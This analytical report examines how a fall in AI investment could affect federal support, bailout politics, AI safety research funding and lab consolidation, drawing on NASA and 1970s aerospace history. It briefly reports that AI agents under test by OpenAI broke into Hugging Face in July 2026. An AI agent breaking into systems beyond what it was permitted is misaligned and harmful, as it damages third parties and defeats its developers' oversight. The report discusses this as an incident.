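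Some officials do not talk as if they were in a race. In September 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, refused to protect the labs from legal liability for harm their models might do. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that the labs "can slow down any time they want to". Trump has written that whoever wins AI wins, but a government that believed this as firmly as Washington believed in the Moon race in 1961 would be unlikely to invite its own labs to slow down.

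### What the government pays now

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year, to reach $16 billion in fiscal 2025. The government spent about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. That is about a fifth of the target and less than half the price of one 200-megawatt campus. Private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. CSIS argues that public money has a different role, funding early ideas such as neural networks long before companies want them. If so, more public money would help the field but do little to keep data centres under construction.

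Contracts are smaller still. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop military uses of AI, under contracts worth up to $200 million each. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned nearly that much from its customers every day. Government loans have gone mainly to the power supply. For example, the Department of Energy lent $1 billion in November 2025 to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy.

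The government has also become a shareholder in technology companies, including Intel, where it exchanged grants for a stake of about 10 percent. Trump told TIME that he would not nationalise the labs. Asked about taking shares in them, he said "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI had reportedly offered 5 percent of itself in July, which would be worth about $42 billion at a valuation of $850 billion (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). But the stake would be a gift to the government, bringing OpenAI political goodwill and no cash. Washington also takes a cut of some of Nvidia's chip sales, so some of the money in these arrangements flows from the AI industry to the state.

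Tax relief is worth more. Since 2025 American companies have been able to deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year they buy it. At the federal rate of 21 percent, a company that buys $100 million of chips saves $21 million in tax in the first year, compared with $4.2 million under the ordinary depreciation schedule. It pays more tax in later years, so the rule works like an interest-free loan. At an interest rate of 7 percent, the lasting gain is about 2.3 percent of the chips' price.

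If two-thirds of Goldman Sachs's $581 billion is spent on equipment, the tax rule could leave companies with up to $65 billion more cash in 2026 and a lasting gain of about $9 billion. But every industry can use the rule, and a lab with no profits has no tax to save yet.

| Federal support | Sum | As a share of $581 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Non-defence AI research, fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion | 0.6% |
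| Pentagon contracts with four labs, over their whole life | up to $0.8 billion | 0.1% |
| Loan for the Three Mile Island reactor | $1 billion | 0.2% |
| Lasting value of the immediate tax deduction | about $9 billion | 1.5% |

The list leaves out other military AI projects and federal agencies' routine AI purchases. Even if the true total were several times larger, AI investment would not fall by half if the federal government lost interest.

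### Requests for help, and the answers

The argument about a rescue began in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a federal backstop for data centre debt. Friar soon withdrew the word "backstop", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major frontier companies and others would replace any that failed. Later that month Sacks warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, and that the country could not "afford to go backwards". *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from The People United, now uses that line against the administration.

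Sacks's two positions are compatible. A government can let one lab fail and still act to keep total spending up.

OpenAI had also asked the White House for loans and tax credits, including an extension of the 35 percent credit for chip factories to AI data centres. If that credit applied to all the equipment in Goldman's figure, it would cost about $135 billion a year, more than the $100 billion that would match Apollo. This was the only proposal on Apollo's scale, and because it was a change to the tax code, it would not have needed a mission or an annual vote.

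As share prices fell in the autumn of 2026, officials said no rescue was needed. *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Bessent saw no "systemic" risk in the boom. He was speaking to investors at an event closed to the press, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, which cites the *Financial Times*. He said that the people behind AI companies had put almost all their own wealth into those companies, but conceded that the industry had not explained its benefits to the public. On 2 November Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that companies with plenty of cash could buy or fund any that got into trouble, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. That is less reassuring if the likely rescuers, such as Nvidia, are losing money because the troubled companies are their customers.

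Critics say that a less visible bailout has already begun. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which provide cash or guarantees, and covert ones, which help through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. Their examples of covert bailouts include the Securities and Exchange Commission's decision to exempt some data centre bonds from its rules, a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026, and a White House request that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. The White House made that request less than two months after Bessent had refused a liability shield.

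Most of this support falls short of a bailout. Faster permits help a company that cannot build quickly enough to meet demand, but not one that cannot pay its rent. The bond exemption is closer to a backstop, because it makes risky debt easier to sell and so spreads the losses more widely.

On 29 October, 13 House Democrats tried to rule out a rescue in advance by introducing a resolution against emergency loans or capital injections for insolvent AI companies. The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) sets out their alternative of ordinary bankruptcy for the companies and federal spending on jobs, unemployment insurance and pensions for everyone else. The resolution is not binding and lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

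Its sponsors will have more influence by then, because the Democrats won both chambers five days later. Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*, expects one of the sponsors, Maxine Waters, to chair the House committee that oversees banking. Some conservatives agree with the sponsors, and Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, urged Republicans to adopt the same position.

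Congress would probably have to approve any rescue of a particular company. Since 2010 the law has barred the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to save a single failing firm. The Fed can still open lending programmes to a broad class of borrowers with the Treasury's approval, as it did for corporate bonds in 2020. Such a programme would help Alphabet or Meta keep borrowing, but would be less useful to a neocloud with a weak credit rating.

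### Two votes in 1971

Congress faced a similar choice twice in 1971, while it was cutting NASA's budget. Lockheed, the country's largest defence contractor, was running out of cash. It had lost money on military contracts, and its new airliner, the TriStar, depended on engines from Rolls-Royce, which went bankrupt that February. Banks would not lend Lockheed more without a government guarantee. Nixon asked Congress to guarantee $250 million in loans, and the bill passed by three votes in the House and one in the Senate. Lockheed finished the airliner and repaid the guaranteed loans by 1977. The government lost nothing and collected about $30 million in fees.

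A few months earlier, Congress had refused to keep funding an American supersonic airliner. Boeing was designing it, the government was covering most of the prototypes' cost, and airlines had reserved more than 100. Nixon argued that the United States would fall behind Britain, France and the Soviet Union, which all had supersonic airliners flying. Opponents objected to the noise, environmental damage and cost. Both chambers voted against the money in March, and the project ended.

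The same president asked the same Congress to help Lockheed and Boeing. Lockheed wanted a loan guarantee, which might never cost the government anything, for an aircraft that was already flying. Its failure would have put tens of thousands of people out of work and endangered a military supplier. Boeing's request was closer to Apollo, because it was for cash to develop a supersonic airliner that did not yet exist, and the main argument for it was a race.

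An AI company seeking a government guarantee for half-built data centres would look more like Lockheed, but the sum would be far larger. Lockheed's $250 million guarantee in 1971 equals about $7 billion today as a share of GDP, while Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a single OpenAI site. Lockheed's guarantee passed the Senate by one vote, so one fifteen times as large would need a much stronger case.

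Lockheed was also hard to replace, whereas the Pentagon has acted as if AI labs are easy to replace. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Losing the government as a customer would have put most Apollo contractors out of business, but Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. By late September Trump was having dinner with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and praising his intelligence. Government favour can evidently come and go within months, so it is a poor basis for borrowing.

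### What a guarantee could do

Replacing half of American AI investment with public money would cost about $290 billion a year, nearly three Apollos. Guaranteeing loans would be much cheaper. If the government guaranteed $290 billion of loans, a fifth of them defaulted, and it recovered half of what it paid out, it would lose $29 billion. A 1990 law requires Congress to budget for the expected loss when it makes the guarantees, so each year's guarantees would need an appropriation a little larger than NASA's recent budget, which is expensive but conceivable.

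A loan guarantee can fix high borrowing costs but not a lack of customers. It would save a neocloud that can repay its loan at 7 percent interest but not at 15, because lenders would charge something near the lower rate. If the neocloud's customers left, the guarantee would only pass the loss from the lender to the taxpayer, and nobody would have a reason to build the next site. Washington could therefore limit a financing panic to a correction fairly cheaply, but it could make up for weak demand only by paying for the data centres itself every year. AI would then depend on annual votes in Congress, as NASA did.

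Federal debt makes such spending harder. Debt held by the public is about 100 percent of GDP, up from less than 30 percent in 1971. At October's long-term interest rate of about 5.3 percent, borrowing $290 billion would add about $15 billion a year in interest. But in March 2020, when the debt was already far higher than in 1971, Congress approved about $2 trillion of relief within weeks. Debt seems to stop governments mainly from spending on things that voters do not mind losing.

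### Who would miss it

A fall in AI spending would hurt more people, and faster, than NASA's decline did. NASA's spending fell from about 0.75 percent of GDP to about 0.2 percent over nine years. If American AI investment halved, the drop would equal 0.9 percent of GDP, perhaps within a year or two, although part of that loss would fall on foreign chipmakers.

Share prices are the larger worry. In the resolution against bailouts, Casar (2026) attributes as much as 75 percent of the returns on the S&P 500 share index since October 2022 to AI-related companies. He adds that one AI company is worth about 16 percent of GDP, while the leading technology company of the 1990s never reached 6 percent. He presents these figures as a warning about the bubble, but they are also the best argument for a rescue, because pension funds and people saving for retirement own many of the shares. He proposes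 helping the savers and letting the companies fail, which would limit the suffering but would not stop AI investment from falling.

Investors already seem to count on political goodwill. On 5 November, two days after the election, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent. Rahman (2026), in *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost*, links the fall to fears that Democrats would scrutinise AI companies and delay data centres. Explanations of a single day's trading are partly guesswork, and AI shares had been sliding for weeks.

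An October 2026 AP-NORC poll found that most adults think AI is developing too fast, and TIME cited a survey in which 71 percent opposed building data centres. Apollo was unpopular too, but its opponents mostly objected to the cost. Many opponents of data centres object to the buildings themselves, which they blame for higher electricity prices and environmental damage. When NASA cut jobs in Huntsville, a union went to court to save them, but towns that never wanted a data centre are unlikely to fight to have one finished.

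This hostility makes an overt bailout dangerous for any politician to propose, and it can slow construction because local governments control land and permits. Help would therefore most likely come in forms that few voters notice, such as tax rules, easier borrowing and exemptions. It would reach profitable companies first.

### China as a reason to pay

People who still expect a rescue usually cite rivalry with China. When Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, predicted a crash, Karthik Tadepalli replied that even a normal American government would support its companies strongly because of Chinese competition, and that a crash would not happen if it gave them whatever they needed. Remmelt said that funding on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act, the 2022 law on semiconductors and science, would be a reason to reconsider. The government has provided nothing close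 to that in the twenty months since. Most of the CHIPS total was itself only authorised, and Congress appropriated about $53 billion for chips. But the exchange took place during a boom, when no company needed rescuing, so this is not yet much of a test of whether the government would step in.

*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, argues that American companies would turn to the military after a crash because defence and security contracts would be the most reliable income left. Those contracts might pay enough to keep a lab's best team, but not enough to keep a data centre in full use. The Pentagon's four 2025 AI contracts would together cover less than a week of Anthropic's compute bill for the coming year.

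The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump spoke of agreeing on "joint guardrails" without giving details. If the rivalry eased, public spending on AI would be harder to justify by pointing to China, just as new space projects were harder to justify once the Moon race was over.

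NASA's history suggests that better relations with China would do little to reduce AI spending. NASA's funding had been falling for years before relations with the Soviet Union improved. AI companies are also spending to beat each other and to serve customers, and better relations would change neither motive. Talks would cut spending directly only if they produced binding limits, for instance on the compute that a lab may use for training. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* asks for something in that direction, calling on labs to slow down and on governments to make safety standards legally binding. If spending fell under a treaty with such limits, the cause would be a deliberate decision rather than a loss of interest, and the money could return if the treaty failed.

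China's AI funding is less exposed to a panic. Chatham House describes a mixture of state investment, subsidies and private capital, spread across universities, smaller companies, hedge funds and the technology giants, and directed at cheap, practical models. It was wrong that language models had stopped improving, but its point about funding does not depend on that claim. Private companies still pay for much of China's frontier work. The national AI fund, which the government set up in 2025, has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), while Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan over three years. But the Chinese state can order its banks and funds to keep lending, whereas Washington would have to persuade a hostile Congress.

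If American investors retreated while Chinese investment continued, China would be catching up as American spending fell. In the late 1960s, by contrast, the Soviet Union fell behind, and the politicians who cut NASA's budget suffered no political consequences. A Chinese lead would give the American government its strongest reason to fund AI, but it might not be enough. In 1971, Congress voted against building a supersonic airliner even though it knew foreign ones were already flying.

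## What a contraction would do to safety research

A fall in AI investment would also affect safety research, which is work on making AI systems behave as intended and on measuring and limiting their dangers. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from the grant-making platform Manifund, estimates that funders outside the labs expect to give about $1.85 billion for this work in 2026. That is less than a quarter of the cost of one 200-megawatt training campus. Funders with steady incomes could keep paying that much through any bust, but much of the money comes from people and institutions whose wealth depends on AI companies.

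### Teams inside the labs

The labs employ their own safety researchers, who test new models, build systems to monitor them and study how they work. Labs do not normally publish what they spend on this work, so it is the largest unknown in the field's funding. It is also the part of that funding that depends most directly on AI revenue.

Anthropic's accounts show roughly how a fall in revenue would affect these teams. A 10 percent fall would cost the company about $6.8 billion a year. If it could not cut its compute bill, it would have to cut its other costs, roughly $20 billion a year, by a third to make up the whole loss. Anthropic could put this off for years by spending the money from its share sale. OpenAI, with its heavy losses, would have to decide much sooner what to cut.

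Labs would probably cut research on the dangers of future models more than safety work that helps them sell current ones. Businesses will not buy an AI agent that leaks their files, so a lab has a commercial reason to keep testing for leaks, but research on dangers that only later models would pose earns nothing now. When NASA ran short of money, Congress protected the Moon landing and cut the studies of what should follow it. A lab would probably protect its next model in the same way.

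Safety researchers who kept their jobs might have more chips for their experiments. A lab whose contracts required it to pay for chips whether or not it used them would have spare ones once customers left.

### Philanthropies, governments and universities

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest outside funder of safety research. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

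| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Tuna and Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own funds; it also invests for profit |
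| Astralis Foundation | not known | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Six smaller funders | about $32 million | about $93 million | Various |

The 2026 total is more than three times the 2025 total, but both are rough. Some money appears in two rows because funders give to each other. Macroscopic's figure includes causes other than AI, and Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target.

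The OpenAI Foundation has not yet published a list of its grants in this area. By late September it had approved more than $750 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, a gap like the one between NASA's appropriations and its outlays.

*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives firmer numbers for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, which committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

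Governments pay for a smaller share of this work, with help from companies. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, runs a pooled research fund of over £27 million called the Alignment Project. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers compute that it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. In the United States, two federal research agencies run a programme called AI Forge, which offers universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

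Universities also apply to private funders such as Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. It gave $10 million for AI safety in 2025. Federal funding does not fall with Nvidia's share price, but Congress decides on it every year, as it did for NASA.

Industry funding for safety research can also shrink without a crash. The Frontier Model Forum, which the leading labs set up, launched a safety fund of more than $10 million in 2023. According to Manifund, the fund has announced no new grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down, even though the labs are in their largest investment boom so far.

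### A few fortunes behind many funders

The table makes safety funding look more varied than it is. Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving, backs Lightcone Commons, and provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, provided the other $34 million of that round and offered Lightcone Commons $10 million.

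According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Good Ventures alone is expected to supply about $1 billion for Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2026. Coefficient has been looking for other donors, who gave more than $200 million across all its causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That was more than twice as much as the year before, but only about a fifth of the total.

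Some of the groups that receive the money also depend heavily on one funder. Epoch AI, for example, received $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. That is a third of a three-year, $68 million grant, which is more than double what Coefficient had given it over the previous four years. FAR.AI, a safety research group, has more diverse funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters.

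The OpenAI Foundation is clearly exposed to a crash because its wealth depends on OpenAI's valuation. Good Ventures' exposure is harder to judge. Moskovitz's fortune began with shares in what is now Meta, one of the biggest spenders on AI, and he and his wife were early investors in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that they moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That reduces their conflict of interest, but the nonprofit would still have less to give if Anthropic's shares fell.

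Coefficient also gives away the shares it receives when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, by default to the Against Malaria Foundation. A crash in those companies would cost the charity money without affecting AI safety grants. Astralis goes further and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, though its donors' other investments could still lose value.

### What Anthropic's shares could add

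Anthropic's stock market listing could bring in far more money than any of these funders now gives. *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels, all in Anthropic shares. The company owns a Public Benefit Fund, to which it has contributed 846.8 million shares. It also adds up to three shares for each one that an employee pledges. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their own shares.

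| Channel | Value at $87.64 a share (23 November 2026) | Value after a 70% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $22 billion |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | about $70 billion | about $21 billion |
| Co-founders' pledge | about $118 billion | about $35 billion |

The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force, and the founders have not settled on recipients or dates. In October the seven founders held stock worth $99 billion at the last private price, which made their 80% pledge worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Four weeks later, the share sale price raised its value to $112 billion, although the founders had not promised any more shares.

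Hardly anyone could get their money out of shares before a crash in the next few months. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for some of theirs. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which they recommend grants later, but the law sets no deadline for those grants.

Nobody has said how much of this would go to AI safety, and global health and animal welfare charities are hoping for some of it too. If the founders gave a tenth of their pledge to safety research over ten years, that would be about $1.1 billion a year at the share sale price, more than Coefficient expects to give in 2026. If the share price fell 70 percent, it would be about $340 million a year.

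The field is already growing in expectation of this money. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster partly because a wave of new donations may be coming, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. For similar reasons, it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, from $175 million to $1 billion. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* quotes Coefficient calling this "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state" and attributing it mostly to expected future giving.

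Safety funders are therefore building capacity before the income to support it arrives, as the labs have done with compute on a much larger scale. They have at least committed money they already control. But BlueDot Impact, which trains people for safety work and makes small grants, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to have about 50 within a year. If the new donations never came, groups like it would have to shrink when their current grants ended.

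### A funder that loses half its wealth

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, with 60 percent of it in AI shares. It gives away 5 percent a year, or $500 million, which is about the legal minimum for an American private foundation. AI shares then fall by 70 percent, a little less than the Nasdaq 100 lost in the dotcom crash, so the foundation's $6 billion becomes $1.8 billion. Its other $4 billion falls by 25 percent, to $3 billion, because a crash of that size would hurt other investments too. The foundation now has $4.8 billion, and giving away 5 percent of that comes to $240 million a year, 52 percent less than before.

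The foundation would have lost 25 percent if it had held no AI shares and 70 percent if it had held only AI shares. Selling AI shares before a crash would therefore greatly reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

The foundation could keep giving $500 million a year instead of holding its payout rate constant. That would now be 10.4 percent of its wealth, and the money would last about 13 years if its investments earned 5 percent a year. A funder who expected the most dangerous period of AI development within a decade would have good reason to do this. Coefficient Giving says shorter expected timelines are one reason it is spending quickly. A crash could lead funders to expect longer timelines, which would weaken their reason to spend fast just when grantees most needed the money.

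A 52 percent fall would cut Coefficient's AI safety giving from $1 billion to $480 million, which is still more than it gave in 2025. But a group that had doubled its staff in the meantime could still struggle to pay them.

The money would also buy more. Suppose a safety group spends half its budget on staff and half on compute, and a crash halves the price of compute and lowers salaries by 10 percent. The same work would cost 30 percent less. Grants of $240 million would pay for work that used to cost $343 million, so the amount of work would fall by 31 percent instead of 52. Hiring would probably also become easier. Coefficient encourages groups to raise salaries to compete for talent, and its staff say there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Large lay-offs at the labs would ease that shortage.

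### Safety work at a shrinking NASA

NASA is a well-documented case of what happens to safety staff when an agency loses funding but still has to perform. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program".

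The commissioners investigating the Challenger accident noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. On the night before the launch, engineers at the booster's maker had argued with NASA managers by telephone about whether the cold would affect the seals, and nobody had thought to invite a safety specialist. The official in charge of safety at NASA headquarters had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

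The Rogers Commission found that NASA had an extensive safety programme during and after the Moon landings, then let it weaken. Safety staff shrank at headquarters and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, while the number of flights grew. At Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center, safety offices reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. A panel on crew safety met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 but had lapsed by 1981.

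The weakness showed in NASA's records of the seals, but nobody put the figures together to look for a trend. NASA had found one damaged O-ring in this type of joint during the first nine shuttle flights, then damage or leaks on more than half of the next 16, including Challenger's last.

The House Committee on Science and Technology's own inquiry, *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), agrees that staff cuts over the previous decade had harmed NASA's oversight of safety. It is more careful about numbers, concluding only that safety staff "may" have suffered more than their share of the losses. NASA as a whole lost about 1,500 people in fiscal 1985, more than half of them engineers, scientists or technicians, and struggled to replace them because industry paid better.

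The same inquiry examined the financial incentives NASA gave its contractors. The company that prepared shuttles for launch could earn a fee of up to 14 percent of its contract's value, mostly for keeping costs down. The part of its pay that reflected its wider safety record was capped at 1 percent.

Budget cuts were only part of the explanation. The Rogers Commission thought NASA had reduced safety work mainly because it had declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982 and believed that routine flights needed less checking. The House Committee on Science and Technology blamed poor technical judgment by managers who had the information and failed to act on it. It also found that pressure to reach 24 flights a year, mainly to reduce the cost of each, had contributed directly to unsafe launches. Congress and the White House had helped create that pressure by demanding a shuttle that could launch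 satellites reliably at a competitive price.

NASA strengthened its safety system after the Challenger accident, but the improvement did not last. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Foam had come off the same place on about one in ten of the earlier flights for which pictures existed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that repeated government cutbacks had pushed the shuttle programme to save money wherever it could. NASA had handed more work to contractors while cutting the staff who oversaw them, and over time managers had undone many of the changes made after Challenger. The board concluded that both the "shoestring budget" and the flight schedule had influenced engineering decisions.

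The Apollo 1 fire is evidence that small budgets are not the only cause of accidents. It happened in January 1967, before most of the cuts, while NASA's staff were hurrying to reach the Moon before 1970. More money would not have slowed them down. AI has also already had an accident while funding was plentiful. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

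The three space accidents all involved pressure to deliver more than the organisation could safely manage. In a boom, the race between labs creates that pressure. A contraction would ease the race but leave labs with compute bills from the boom, fewer staff and an urgent need for revenue, which is closer to NASA's position in 1986. A lab in that position might release a model after shorter tests, or let agents do more with less supervision, because customers would pay for it.

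Outside checks would matter more in a contraction, because a lab's own safety staff, like Marshall's, work for the organisation they are judging. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently, provides such checks. But Coefficient's staff have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, so a crash could weaken outside checks as well as internal ones.

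### More time, or only less money

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a bust would help them. Todd has argued that a crash in AI shares would shrink donors' wealth and make people who had warned about AI look alarmist. Others would welcome a bust because it would slow AI development and leave more time to work out how to control AI.

Both sides are partly right, and which is closer to the truth depends on whether a bust slows AI more than it shrinks safety research. The table combines the 52 percent fall in one funder's giving with the two slowdowns from Tadepalli's formula, 27 percent if a lab halves its research compute and 50 percent if it also loses half its labour. It shows how much safety research would be done before AI reached a given level of ability, compared with no bust.

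| Pace of AI progress | Time to reach a given ability | Safety research, if costs stay the same | Safety research, if costs fall by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 48% | 69% |
| 27% slower | 37% longer | 66% | 94% |
| 50% slower | Twice as long | 96% | 137% |

A bust therefore leaves researchers better prepared only if it slows AI a lot and makes safety work cheaper. If the labs survived and kept improving their models, as Leicht expects, researchers would be worse prepared. This calculation assumes that a dollar of research is equally useful whenever it is spent, but researchers learn most from the newest models, so some work has to wait until those models exist. Governments, however, need time to write laws and train inspectors, and extra years would help them even if research budgets were smaller.

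Some donors keep AI shares for a related reason, known as mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and the donor has more to spend when the danger is greatest. If AI stalls, the donor loses money, but the risks have receded and the money is less urgently needed. On this view, the 52 percent loss in the example is acceptable.

That works only if share prices rise with the danger, and they may not. The price competition that Marcus expects could ruin the labs' shareholders while the models kept improving. Donors would then have less money even though AI remained just as dangerous. Todd himself noted that a crash could happen while AI kept advancing, for instance because companies were slow to adopt it. A mixed portfolio would protect safety research better against this kind of crash but would gain less in a boom.

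### Credibility and the chance to regulate

Leicht thinks the larger loss would be political. *Bubble Politics* argues that people who work on AI policy earned their influence by being right that AI would move faster than most officials expected. Most have kept quiet in public about evidence that pointed the other way. After a crash, officials would find the boldest forecasts in old memos and meeting notes. Rules against catastrophic risks would suffer most because they already lack firm support on either the left or the right. Many on the right dislike regulation, and many on the left doubt that AI is advancing as fast as Silicon Valley says.

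A crash should change people's view of the risks less than their view of the companies. A share price measures expected profit, and an AI agent that can break into other computers can still do so after its maker's shares have halved. But Leicht's point is about what officials would believe, which depends on whether their concern rests on forecasts or on things that have already happened.

By late 2026, concern about AI rested on actual events as well as expectations about future AI. The break-in at Hugging Face had already happened, and the public's complaints about data centres concern electricity bills more than future superintelligence. AI share prices slid that autumn, yet in November Trump and Xi were still discussing guardrails. This suggests that concern about AI is less tied to share prices than it was when Leicht wrote in 2025, though the fall was mild and a real crash could change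 the mood much more.

Campaigners for tighter restrictions on AI see a crash as their best opportunity short of a disaster. They expect that politicians would have less reason to listen to executives, who would be busy saving their companies. They think artists, environmentalists and workers who already object to AI could then join together to win limits on compute, rules on copying data and liability for harmful products. Some of the campaigners concede that rules aimed at human-level AI would become harder to pass, because the public would doubt that it was coming.

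Past crises give only limited reason to expect that a crash would lead to AI safety laws, because Congress tends to legislate against the harm that has just occurred. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened company accounting. After the Apollo fire, it created a panel to advise NASA on safety. An AI crash would mainly hurt investors and lenders, so the most likely new laws would make companies disclose leases and guarantees that they now keep off their balance sheets. Such laws would do little to make developers test models before release.

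Even a well-aimed reform can miss the next problem. The panel that Congress created after the fire studied many parts of the shuttle, but the Rogers Commission found no sign that the panel had examined the details of the booster joint.

The campaigners also overlook that a crash could weaken their own side of the argument, because some of its money comes from the industry. According to Canelakes, Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. If Anthropic had to save cash, such donations would be easier to cut than a compute contract.

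A rescue might give governments more influence than a crash alone. A lab that needed a federal loan guarantee would find it hard to refuse outside testing or inspections as a condition. Congress would have to ask for them, though, and many of the members most worried about AI companies want to rule out any rescue.

Leicht expects a small crash to do some good if people who take AI seriously keep their credibility, and advises those who made bold predictions to stay quiet for a while. Officials now tend to judge AI by the latest product, but Leicht thinks some of the gravest risks come from models that labs use internally before releasing them. If a crash made officials stop judging AI by its latest product, they might pay more attention to those internal models.

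## What a contraction would do to the number of labs and to who holds the compute

A contraction would probably leave fewer labs, with other companies taking over the staff and chips of those that failed. Aerospace is a weaker precedent for this than it looks. Two of the three companies that built the stages of the Saturn V rocket merged with other firms in 1967, the year Congress cut NASA's budget request by 10 percent, but the cuts explain very little of either merger.

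### The aerospace mergers of 1967

North American Aviation built the Apollo spacecraft and the rocket's second stage. Nearly all its sales went to the government, and its chief executive, Lee Atwood, had hoped since about 1959 to merge with a company in civilian markets, according to *The Jet Makers* (Bright, 1978). After the Apollo fire of January 1967, investigators criticised the company's technical and managerial competence, and this pushed it into merging with Rockwell-Standard, a maker of car parts, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *North American Aviation*.

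Bright thinks the merger probably came just in time. Apollo work soon began to wind down, and North American's prospects looked grim until it won the contracts for the B-1 bomber in 1970 and the space shuttle in 1972. The merger helped the company survive the space cuts, though they did not cause it.

Douglas Aircraft, which built the third stage, got into trouble because it sold too many airliners too quickly. Orders for its new DC-9 jet rose sharply from late 1965. Douglas doubled its workforce within a year, but people it had laid off earlier refused to come back, so many of its recruits were poorly qualified. Bright reports that production costs had risen 48 percent by June 1966, while deliveries fell months behind. The government agreed to guarantee part of a bank loan, but the banks had lost confidence in the Douglas family, which ran the company.

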